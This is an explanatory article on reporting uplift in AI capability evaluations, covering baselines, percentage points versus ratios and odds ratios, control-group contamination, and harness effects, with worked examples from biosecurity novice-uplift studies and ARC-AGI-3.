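# Presenting uplift results in AI capability evaluations: baselines, bounded metrics and common misreadings

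## What an uplift figure measures

In AI evaluations, uplift is the change in performance, measured against a stated baseline, that comes from AI assistance or from a newer or better-equipped model. An uplift figure combines two results into one number, and there is more than one way to combine them.

Suppose people succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI and 17% of the time with it. The difference is 17 − 5 = 12 percentage points, and the ratio is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4. Both figures are accurate, but on their own "12 points" sounds modest and "3.4 times" sounds dramatic, and a reader given only one of them cannot work out either success rate. In 100 attempts with AI, an average of 17 succeed, 12 more than without it, and 83 still fail.

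The pair comes from a real experiment. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult questions from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, all of them computer work, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use large language models and others had only the ordinary internet. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The abstract leads with a different number again, 4.16 times, and the paper labels the interval around it as an odds-ratio interval. (An odds ratio compares successes per failure, and it comes out higher than the plain ratio whenever AI helps.)

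Expressing uplift as a ratio rather than a difference can change whether a result counts as alarming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, and suggests 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that a safety study should be large enough to detect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, uses differences instead. A result turns red on its risk chart only if it is statistically significant and the difference exceeds 10% of the metric's range. A rise from 5% to 17% exceeds that 10% threshold but is a ratio of only 3.4, while a rise from 1% to 6% is a ratio of 6 but a difference of only 5 points.

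### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | The change in performance attributable to AI access, or to a better model or set-up, against a stated baseline; it can be negative | 5% without AI and 17% with it: an uplift of 12 percentage points |
| Baseline | The performance against which the change is measured | The 5% |
| Control group | Participants who do the same tasks without the assistance under test | Novices with web search but no language model |
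| Randomised trial | A study in which chance decides who gets the assistance | A coin toss gives each volunteer model access or none |
| Percentage point | The unit for the plain difference between two percentages | 5% to 17% is 12 percentage points, though it is a 240% increase |
| Bounded metric | A score with a fixed minimum and maximum | Accuracy: a group that starts at 95% can gain 5 points at most |
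| Confidence interval | A range around an estimate that reflects chance variation; across many repeated studies, about 95% of 95% intervals would contain the true value | 2.63 to 6.87, around the 4.16 of Zhang and colleagues |

Press reports regularly confuse percent with percentage points. In a trial at Anthropic, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI users averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, and describes the AI users as scoring "17 percent lower". The gap is 17 percentage points, which is about 25% of the 67% score. This is a negative uplift, meaning that access to AI made people do worse on this measure.

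That trial assigned the assistant at random, and the control group worked with documentation and web search, as The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* describes. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more experienced than those who don't, in which case a comparison of scores mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the person. Zhang and colleagues randomised only part of their study. They randomly assigned each of their 47 participants with science and engineering backgrounds to one condition, while ten participants from other fields switched between working with and without models from one task to the next. Switching also guards against differences between people, since each person works in both conditions.

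Control groups in this field usually have internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes this as common practice but notes that search engines now have AI built in, so control participants may get AI help without looking for it. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a search view without Google's AI summaries.

Some writers use "baseline" to mean a control group's score, while others use it to mean the same people's score before they received the AI. The second kind of baseline can mislead. Suppose a class scores 5% in March, gets a chatbot, and scores 17% in June. Some of the 12-point gain may come from three months of practice, and without a control group nobody can tell how much.

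### Two comparisons under one name

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describe human uplift studies as measuring how much access to a language model changes people's performance on a task relative to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without that access. No one can observe the same person both with and without AI at the same moment, so studies use a control group to estimate the counterfactual. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had worked on studies ranging from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

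The other comparison sets a model against an earlier or less well-equipped one. An evaluator may test a new release against its predecessor, or keep the model fixed and add tools, fine-tuning (further training on specialised material) or a scaffold, the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, for example, reports an automation rate, the share of freelance-style projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human's. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%, a 7.5-point gain that the Center describes as "roughly double". The best agent had managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The newer models also ran with stronger scaffolding, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects changes in both model and scaffold, and these figures alone do not separate the two effects.

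OpenAI also uses the word "uplift" for results of this kind. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The gains are nearly equal in percentage points (23 and 22), but the ratios are 2.0 and 2.7. The baseline is the March agents, not researchers working without agents, so the figures do not show how much more research OpenAI gets done. OpenAI also cautioned that part of the rise could come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

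A better model often helps the person using it less than its own score would suggest. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models working alone. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 on a scale from 0 to 1, while novices with access to models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical life-science research, the models scored 0.605 and the assisted novices 0.422. The novices did not get the most out of the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, assisted novices did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. So if a model's score on a test rises from 5% to 17%, the scores of people using it will not necessarily rise by the same amount.

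The gap may be wider in physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large randomised trial in a real laboratory. Participants who used language models more did not perform better, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any individual model.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether people working with AI contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies to specify in advance the features of the set-up that could raise the result, such as the model's fine-tuning, the tools it comes with, and participants' familiarity with it. A change in any of these can change the uplift that people get.

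### The dispute over the word

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of 33 guidelines, avoids "uplift" as a primary label for two reasons.

One problem with the word "uplift" is that it presumes improvement, when AI access can help, do nothing or do harm. The guidelines warn that this can bias a study's design, analysis and reporting, and prefer "treatment effect", the usual term in statistics, which doesn't imply a direction. The quiz result at Anthropic shows why the word is awkward. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some such studies find no increase in performance, but they keep the term because the field has settled on it.

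The other complaint is that organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. On the guidelines' reading, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tied it to what bad actors could do in the real world. Anthropic uses it mainly for weapons risks and doesn't give a methodological definition, while OpenAI has applied it to changes between versions of a model. Marketing analysts and statisticians use "uplift modelling" to mean predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment.

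This second complaint seems to conflate a mild problem with a serious one. According to the guidelines' own glossary, the safety sense and the performance sense both concern whether AI access makes people more capable at something. They differ in whether that is good news. A reader who confuses them will misjudge the stakes but still know what the researchers measured. Confusing people with models is worse, because the reader is then wrong about whose capability changed.

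The guidelines propose replacing the term "human uplift study" with a description of the design that names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the counterfactual. The quiz study would become a randomised trial estimating the effect of a GPT-4o-based assistant on quiz scores, for mainly junior Python developers new to the library, compared with documentation and web search. This is clearly better, because the description fits negative results as well as positive ones and cannot be mistaken for a claim about AI in general. It also makes a missing comparator obvious, because the description would be incomplete without one.

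This wording has drawbacks. It is too long for a headline or chart title, and it suits only trials on people, so model-against-model comparisons need different wording. The direction implied by "uplift" can also be useful, because someone worried about weapons mainly wants to know whether AI makes an attacker more capable. Safety policies already use the term, so results from a study that drops it have to be translated back before anyone can check them against a threshold. Naming the four elements also doesn't specify how to express the effect of AI access, which can still be 12 points or 3.4 times. The guidelines deal with effect sizes separately. According to their own text, they have not yet had systematic review or pilot testing.

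A modest compromise is to keep the word "uplift", report negative results with a minus sign, and state the four elements next to the number. Some researchers would still find that too little information. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for several measurements at key points in the work instead of a single yes-or-no test of whether uplift occurred. In that study, invented details about the laboratory equipment substantially confused volunteers who used AI, and a final success rate would not have shown why they struggled.

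### Who uses the figures

Developers use uplift results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but they word their commitments differently. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices and Anthropic on models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer whose threshold rests on "material uplift" without defining how much is material. Without that definition, a rise from 5% to 17% could be judged either above or below the threshold. The evidence can also be hard to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) identifies Anthropic as the only developer then running uplift trials with biology experts, and notes that the trials follow no common standard and that outsiders cannot replicate them.

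Regulators encounter uplift figures through laws that require AI evaluations more broadly. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Human uplift studies are one source of evidence for these evaluations.

Forecasters use uplift figures in their models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability, and estimates it for several kinds of attack. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that the tools multiplied this value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March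 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. These figures are self-reported, with no control group, and METR gives tentative reasons to doubt their size.

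## Choosing the baseline

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to language models scored 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, one of eight task sets, which covers practical work with disease-causing organisms. The uplift calculated from this score depends on the baseline. Novices with only the internet scored 10.4%, which gives an uplift of 30.9 percentage points. Human experts scored 31.0%, which gives 10.3 points. Language models working without any person averaged 41.1%, which gives 0.2 points.

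None of these is the "real" uplift. Each baseline goes with its own question, and most come with a typical way of going wrong.

| Baseline | Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People with the internet but no AI | What does AI add to what people can already look up? | Control participants get AI help anyway |
| People with no tools | What does AI add to what people know already? | AI gets credit for facts that a web search would have found |
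| Human experts | Does AI bring novices up to a trained person's level? | Experts work under different conditions |
| An earlier model | What has improved since the last release? | The set-up changed along with the model |
| The same model without tools | What do the tools or the scaffold add? | Tools tuned to one test may do nothing elsewhere |
| The model working alone | Does the person add anything to the model's answer? | The average model and the best model give different results |
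| Random guessing | Does the score show any knowledge at all? | The chance score depends on the question format |

For decisions about misuse, internet access is usually the sensible baseline, because a would-be attacker already has it. A no-tools baseline is harder to defend. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers already had editors that completed code before Copilot, so a study whose control group used a bare text editor would overstate Copilot's uplift. The interviewees described control groups ranging from those with only basic internet search to those with access to human experts or alternative software.

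Random guessing is a useful check on the other baselines. In the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the similar Virology Capabilities Test, each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer to 6.25% of four-statement questions, 3.1% of five-statement questions and about 0.1% of ten-statement questions. The internet-only novices scored 5.1% on the virology test. That is close to the chance score on the shorter questions, so the control group may have shown very little virology knowledge, even with internet access.

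### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

In the February 2026 study, the ten participants who switched between conditions answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The 47 randomised participants did the long coding tasks, typically one each.

| Task set | Cohort | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 10, alternating | 60 | 1.5 hours |
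| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10, alternating | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 10, alternating | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 10, alternating | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10, alternating | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | 10, alternating | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 47, randomised | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | 47, randomised | 1 | 13 hours |

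The ten participants strictly alternated between tasks with models and tasks without, and a spreadsheet set which condition each person started in. Comparing people with themselves accounts for differences in ability, but other biases remain. A participant might remember something a model explained on the previous task, which would raise the control score and shrink the uplift. They might also put less effort into the tasks without AI, which would inflate the uplift. Participants knew which condition they were in, since access to a chatbot can't be hidden from the person using it.

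These worries seem too small to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points. The small number of participants is a bigger limitation. Six of the eight task sets, including both in the table below, depend on the same ten people, however many questions they answered. "Novice" was also a loose label. It covered participants who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments, yet one person in the internet-only condition wrote of drawing on past laboratory work.

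| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | Shown only in a chart |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |

### Assisted novices against the model alone

Novices with models outscored the control group on seven of the eight task sets, but they often scored lower than the models alone. The widest such gap in the published scores is on the molecular biology test, where novices with models scored 23.9 points below the models alone, which is a negative uplift if the model is the baseline.

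Part of the reason seems to be that people overrode good answers. About 83% of the assisted participants mentioned checking what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking is usually sensible, but a novice who can't judge an answer will sometimes replace a right one with a wrong one.

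On Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices beat the average model working alone by 17.1 points but the best model by only 6.7, so the size of their lead depends on the choice of baseline. Zhang and colleagues take the lead as a sign that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended questions. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. This was the smallest of the six question sets, with 18 questions and one participant on each, and the team stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants found questions from it posted in full online. The novices also had up to four hours, several models to compare and a research tool with web access, while each model working alone got a single prompt with no worked examples. Some of the lead could come from the extra time and tools.

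The model-alone score shows why someone assessing misuse should not treat the internet-only comparison as the maximum uplift. The ten novices' gains reflect the habits they had in 2025, and a user who pasted in the molecular biology questions and copied out the answers could have done better.

### Did novices beat experts?

According to the abstract, novices with models outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. They led by 5.5 points on the virology test and 10.3 on the human pathogen test. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, 0.325 to 0.253.

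Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. So the expert baseline measures how well specialists do when working alone and fairly quickly, which is not how they normally work on difficult problems.

It is hard to say how much this matters. The internet-only novices had the same 90 minutes, and their scores hardly changed during the session, so time alone did little for people without the background. An expert could probably make better use of an extra hour. The assisted novices kept improving on the human pathogen test, so some of their lead over the experts on that test came late in the session. Participants had to submit a best guess every 30 minutes, so the existing data allow a fairer comparison between the novices' guesses at 30 minutes and the experts' answers.

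On the human pathogen scores, novices with models led the experts by 10.3 points, and the average model on its own led them by 10.1. These averages don't show whether AI made novices better than experts, or whether the AI was better than the experts and the novices did about as well as the AI. The study had no group of experts with access to models, which would help show whether expertise still matters when everyone has the same tools.

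The scores support only the narrower claim that novices with several models and up to an hour and a half per question outscored experts who had at most half an hour and no AI. This is still striking, because novices with the same time limit and only the internet scored about a third as high as the experts on one test and less than a quarter as high on the other.

### Giving both groups the key paper

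Long-Form Virology was the one task set where access to models produced no gain. The control group scored 0.582 and the assisted group 0.534, and the difference of 4.8 points was not statistically significant.

Both groups had received the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, because participants had to interpret a paper they already had instead of finding the right literature. In effect, the baseline had changed from "the internet" to "the internet plus the most useful document on it". Consistent with this explanation, the models tested alone did not get the paper but had web access and consistently found the appropriate literature. If models help most with finding sources, giving both groups the paper would remove most of the uplift a model could provide.

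The explanation remains a hypothesis, because no group attempted the task without the paper. Other features of the task also make the result hard to read:

- Only 15 people took part.
- The control group did better on three of the six parts and the assisted group clearly better on one, which could be noise or could mean that models help with some kinds of step and hinder others.
- The instructions to participants left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria on the final part, so the markers used the remaining seven.

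The comparison with models alone is weaker still. Assisted novices beat the average model on this task, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as a zero. A refusal does not show that a model lacks the ability, so this baseline measures safeguards as well as capability.

### Comparing models: ARC-AGI-3

Comparisons between models involve the same choices, even without participants to recruit. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of small puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best frontier model at the March 2026 release, with a score of 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

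The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model receives and can retain between moves. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them. From a baseline of 0.50%, the improvement is 62.2 points on one harness and 99.4 on the other.

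Even the effect of the harness isn't a single number. The 62.7% came from Astra's maximum reasoning setting and the 99.9% from a lower one, so the headline pair differs in two respects. At matching settings the gap varies a good deal:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

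ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance.

The foundation had originally resisted such scores. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the official leaderboard runs without a harness, partly because of an experiment with hand-built ones. Researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. A baseline of "the same model without tools" would have shown an uplift of 97.1 percentage points in the first game, which would have been a poor guide to the second.

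OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standardised approach without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

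Both sides have a point. A shared minimal interface is better for comparing models from different companies, and the settings that OpenAI uses in its own products are better for estimating what a customer will get. The argument against hand-built harnesses applies less to the Provider Adapter, because it stores reasoning and shortens histories in any task and contains no strategy for these games. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

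Reports sometimes omit the harness labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens with the 99.9% and doesn't mention a harness. Many reports then compare that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mismatch and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The mismatched pair gives an improvement of 92.1 points, compared with 54.9 when both models use the Standard harness. Sol's 38.3% can't serve as the matching baseline for the 99.9%, because it comes from the public games and the official scores come from a restricted set.

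The safer figure to compare with the March launch is 62.7%. The launch tests already carried each model's whole reply over to its next turn, which sounds close to what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness, although the paper did not use that name.

Every ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on a human baseline. For each level a model completes, the scoring formula divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model earns (10 ÷ 100)² = 1% for that level. If the human had needed 20, the same play would have earned 4%.

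It therefore matters which people set the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the reference for a level is the median player among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten finished each one. It does not mean that a typical person would score 100%, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A model at 62.7% may therefore be below the official human baseline but above an average person, though the 62.7% and 48% scores come from different sets of games.

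### Baselines that move

Everything so far assumes a fixed baseline, but the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 described several ways in which it changes while researchers measure against it.

Participants in the control group may use AI even though they aren't supposed to. One interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients who don't receive the drug probably can't get it elsewhere. A control participant with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds. Suppose the true success rates are 5% without AI and 17% with it, and a quarter of the control group uses AI and does as well as the treated group. The control group's success rate rises to 8%, and the measured uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 9. This contamination makes AI look less helpful than it is, so a safety study may underestimate the risk.

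The interviewees suggested monitoring, separate schedules for the two groups, laptops that block AI sites, and an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Dropping those who confess can still bias the results, since they may differ from the people who complied. Paying for good performance encourages realistic effort, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers and logged model use on their own platform, though they could not rule out use elsewhere.

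Participants in a control group can be exposed to AI even when they follow the rules because, as the interviewees noted, everyday tools increasingly have it built in. Zhang and colleagues kept Google's AI summaries away from the control group, which gives a clean estimate of what language models add to conventional search, but conventional search is becoming harder to get. A regulator who asks what a new chatbot would add to the tools people already have would want the summaries left on, which would probably make the uplift smaller. Either design is acceptable as long as the report states which one it used.

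The model under test can also change during a study. One interviewee described a model that kept its name but began refusing many more requests after an update the researchers had not asked for and could not reverse. If such an update reaches only some participants, the treated group has received two different treatments. If it reaches all of them, the comparison with the control group may still hold, but the result describes a product that changed during the study rather than a particular version. Zhang and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their data collection and they added it to the available tools. Only 11% of participants used it, and the team found no significant effect on the results. The interviewees' preferred solution is for developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, which researchers can't arrange by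 themselves.

As openly available models improve over time, the realistic alternative to a new model may be last year's free model rather than a search engine. Updating the baseline to match keeps the comparison relevant, but it can hide the total change, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. For example, if four successive models bring novices' success rate to 5%, 9%, 13% and 17%, a reviewer who compares each model only with the previous one will see a small uplift of 4 points each time, even though the rate has more than tripled overall.

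Repeating an old study does not fully solve this. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in days, but a human study needs new participants, who will have had more practice with AI than the earlier group. The interviewees instead wanted it to become convention for researchers to name the technology or way of working that the AI displaces, and to use standard control conditions for common settings. A study could also report two baselines, one that matches what people have now and one that stays fixed from year to year.

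## Five ways to express the same improvement

Researchers commonly use five measures to turn a pair of success rates into one number. In the formulas below, p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ is the rate with it, both written as fractions, so 5% is 0.05. Relative change is the risk ratio minus one, so the two share a row.

| Measure | Formula | Possible values | From 5% to 17% | Plain reading |
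|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₁ − p₀ | −100 to +100 percentage points | 12 points | 12 more successes in 100 attempts |
| Risk ratio (relative change) | p₁ ÷ p₀ (minus 1) | 0 to 1 ÷ p₀ | 3.4 (+240%) | 3.4 times as many successes |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] | 0 to infinity | 3.9 | 3.9 times as many successes per failure |
| Share of the gap closed | (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) | 100% at most; negative if AI makes things worse | 12.6% | 12.6% of the failures disappear |
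| Attempts per extra success | 1 ÷ (p₁ − p₀) | 1 or more if AI helps; negative if it harms | 8.3 | One extra success for every 8.3 assisted attempts |

The odds ratio compares the odds of success in the two groups, where odds are successes divided by failures. At a 5% success rate the odds are 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053. At 17% they are 17 ÷ 83 = 0.205, which is 3.9 times as high. The odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio of 3.4 because it reflects the drop in failures from 95 to 83 as well as the rise in successes, and 3.4 × (95 ÷ 83) = 3.9. When success is rare in both groups, failures hardly change and the two ratios are nearly equal.

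The share of the gap closed measures the same improvement as a reduction in failures. The failure rate falls from 95% to 83%, a drop of 12 points, which is 12.6% of 95. This measure usually looks modest when the baseline is low and impressive when it is high. *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) reports one improvement both ways. The paper presents a tool that predicts whether a software project will accept a proposed code change, and scores it by AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, with a maximum of 100%. The tool averaged about 85%, which the paper describes as a relative improvement of 14–23% over the previous best tool and a "normalized" improvement of 44–54%. The relative figures imply that the older tool scored roughly 69% to 75%. Rising from those scores to 85% closes about 41% to 51% of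 the gap to a perfect score, so "normalized improvement" seems to be the share of the gap closed, or something close to it. A reader who saw only the normalized figures could easily think the relative improvement was two or three times as large as it was.

The last measure comes from medicine, where the "number needed to treat" is how many patients must take a drug for one more of them to recover. For AI, it is the number of assisted attempts that yield one extra success, here 8.3. AI users succeed 17 times in 100, or once in every 5.9 attempts, but some of those successes would have happened anyway, so it is a mistake to read 8.3 as the number of attempts per success. The measure is also awkward to use when AI has little effect. As the difference in success rates shrinks towards zero, the number grows without limit, and if the difference turns negative, it jumps to a large negative number.

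### The same data in two orders

Which of two improvements is larger often depends on the measure. The table shows all five measures, calculated from the success rates that OpenAI estimated for its agents in March and October on research tasks of two lengths.

| Measure | Two to four hours (23% to 46%) | Four to eight hours (13% to 35%) | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 23 points | 22 points | Shorter tasks, barely |
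| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 2.7 | Longer tasks |
| Odds ratio | 2.9 | 3.6 | Longer tasks |
| Share of the gap closed | 29.9% | 25.3% | Shorter tasks |
| Attempts per extra success | 4.3 | 4.5 | Shorter tasks, barely |

The longer and shorter tasks nearly tie on the difference and on the number of attempts. If the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, rounding alone could reverse a one-point lead. The disagreement between the other two measures is more reliable, because rounding could not reverse the longer tasks' lead on the risk ratio or the shorter tasks' lead on the share of the gap closed.

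The reversal happens because the risk ratio divides by the baseline. On the longer tasks, where the baseline was 13%, the agents needed to reach only 26% to double their success rate. To match the longer tasks' ratio of 2.7, they would have needed about 62% on the shorter ones.

The choice of measure even determines whether longer tasks appear to be catching up. The gap between the agents' success rates on shorter and longer tasks grew slightly, from 10 percentage points in March to 11 in October, but the longer-task rate rose from 57% to 76% of the shorter-task rate. Someone deciding which tasks to give an agent next week would probably care more about the 11-point gap, since the agent will still fail more often on longer tasks. The ratio is more informative for someone studying how quickly agents are learning to handle long tasks. None of the five measures reflects that a finished eight-hour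 task is probably worth more than a finished two-hour one.

Press coverage sometimes switches between measures. The opening summary of TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the current success rate for the shorter tasks, 46%, but only the change for the longer ones, "more than doubled". Both statements are correct, and the article later gives the earlier and current rates for both groups. Readers who stop at the summary won't learn that success on the shorter tasks also doubled, or that the agents still fail at about two-thirds of the longer ones.

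A risk ratio has a maximum because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In the same article, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing software for inference and serving systems, which run finished models for users. If the agents became perfect at both, the ratio would be 1.3 for monitoring and 4 for the software. Ranking tasks by risk ratio would therefore favour those where the agents started with low success rates.

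### Which biology task showed the most uplift?

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the ranking depends even more on the measure. The table compares two of the question sets with Fragment, one of the coding tasks in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 0.167 | 0.778 | 61.1 points | 4.7 | 17.5 | 73% |
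| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 30.9 points | 4.0 | 6.1 | 34% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 22.6 points | 5.4 | 7.1 | 24% |

The virology test has the smallest difference but the largest ratio. Fragment shows the largest improvement on every measure except the ratio, and its difference is 2.7 times that of the virology test. If a safety team used Vaccaro and colleagues' example ratio of 5 as its threshold for concern, the virology result would exceed it but Fragment's would not.

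In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues describe the human pathogen test as the most extreme case, with performance up about fourfold. Yet their scores give higher ratios for the other two tasks, and a difference for Fragment that is nearly twice as large. The human pathogen test does show a bigger difference than the virology test, so they may have ranked the results by difference but reported the size as a ratio.

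The mean scores in this table are also not always success rates. The two question sets give no partial credit, so an average of 0.277 means that 27.7% of answers were right. But in Long-Form Virology, markers awarded points against a list of criteria. An average of 0.5 there could mean that half the participants completed everything and the rest nothing, or that everyone got halfway.

Fragment may belong with the question sets, because its scores may include partial credit. Fifteen people did each coding task, and Fragment's average scores were 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them. These are 1/6 and 7/9 after rounding, so they would fit one success among six people without models and seven among nine with them. But partial credit could produce the same averages, and then the odds ratio of 17.5 would not describe anyone's odds of success.

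The difference works best with partial credit, because it is still a change in the average score. The ratio and the share of the gap closed also make sense as comparisons of averages, provided that zero means no credit and 1 means full credit. The odds ratio and the number of attempts per extra success need a yes-or-no outcome. In Long-Form Virology, the assisted group averaged 4.8 points less than the control group, so the formula for attempts per extra success gives 1 ÷ (−0.048), or about −21. This doesn't mean that AI caused one lost success in every 21 attempts, because the scores are averages of points and don't show how many attempts succeeded.

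### The "4.16 times" headline

The same paper's abstract gives the 4.16 without mentioning odds, describing novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than the control group.

Readers could take the phrase in three ways, and each gives a different success rate from a 5% baseline:

- If accuracy rises *by* 4.16 times the baseline, which is the literal sense of "4.16 times more", it reaches 5% + 20.8% = 25.8%.
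- If accuracy is 4.16 times *as high*, it reaches 20.8%.
- If the *odds* are 4.16 times as high, it reaches 18.0%.

In the last calculation, a success rate of 5% means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219. Dividing these odds by one plus themselves converts them back to a success rate of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 0.180, or 18%.

The figure of 4.16 fits the paper's adjusted accuracies only as an odds ratio, which is also the label on the interval. Rounding could explain the small gap between 18.0% and "just over 17%", since an unrounded baseline of 4.8%, for example, would give 17.3%. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, an assisted accuracy of just over 17% would need a baseline of about 4.2%, which would round to 4%, not 5%.

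So the assisted novices were about 3.5 times as accurate as the control group. The rounded accuracies give 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4, and the unrounded ones were probably closer to 3.6. A direct conversion is also possible:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

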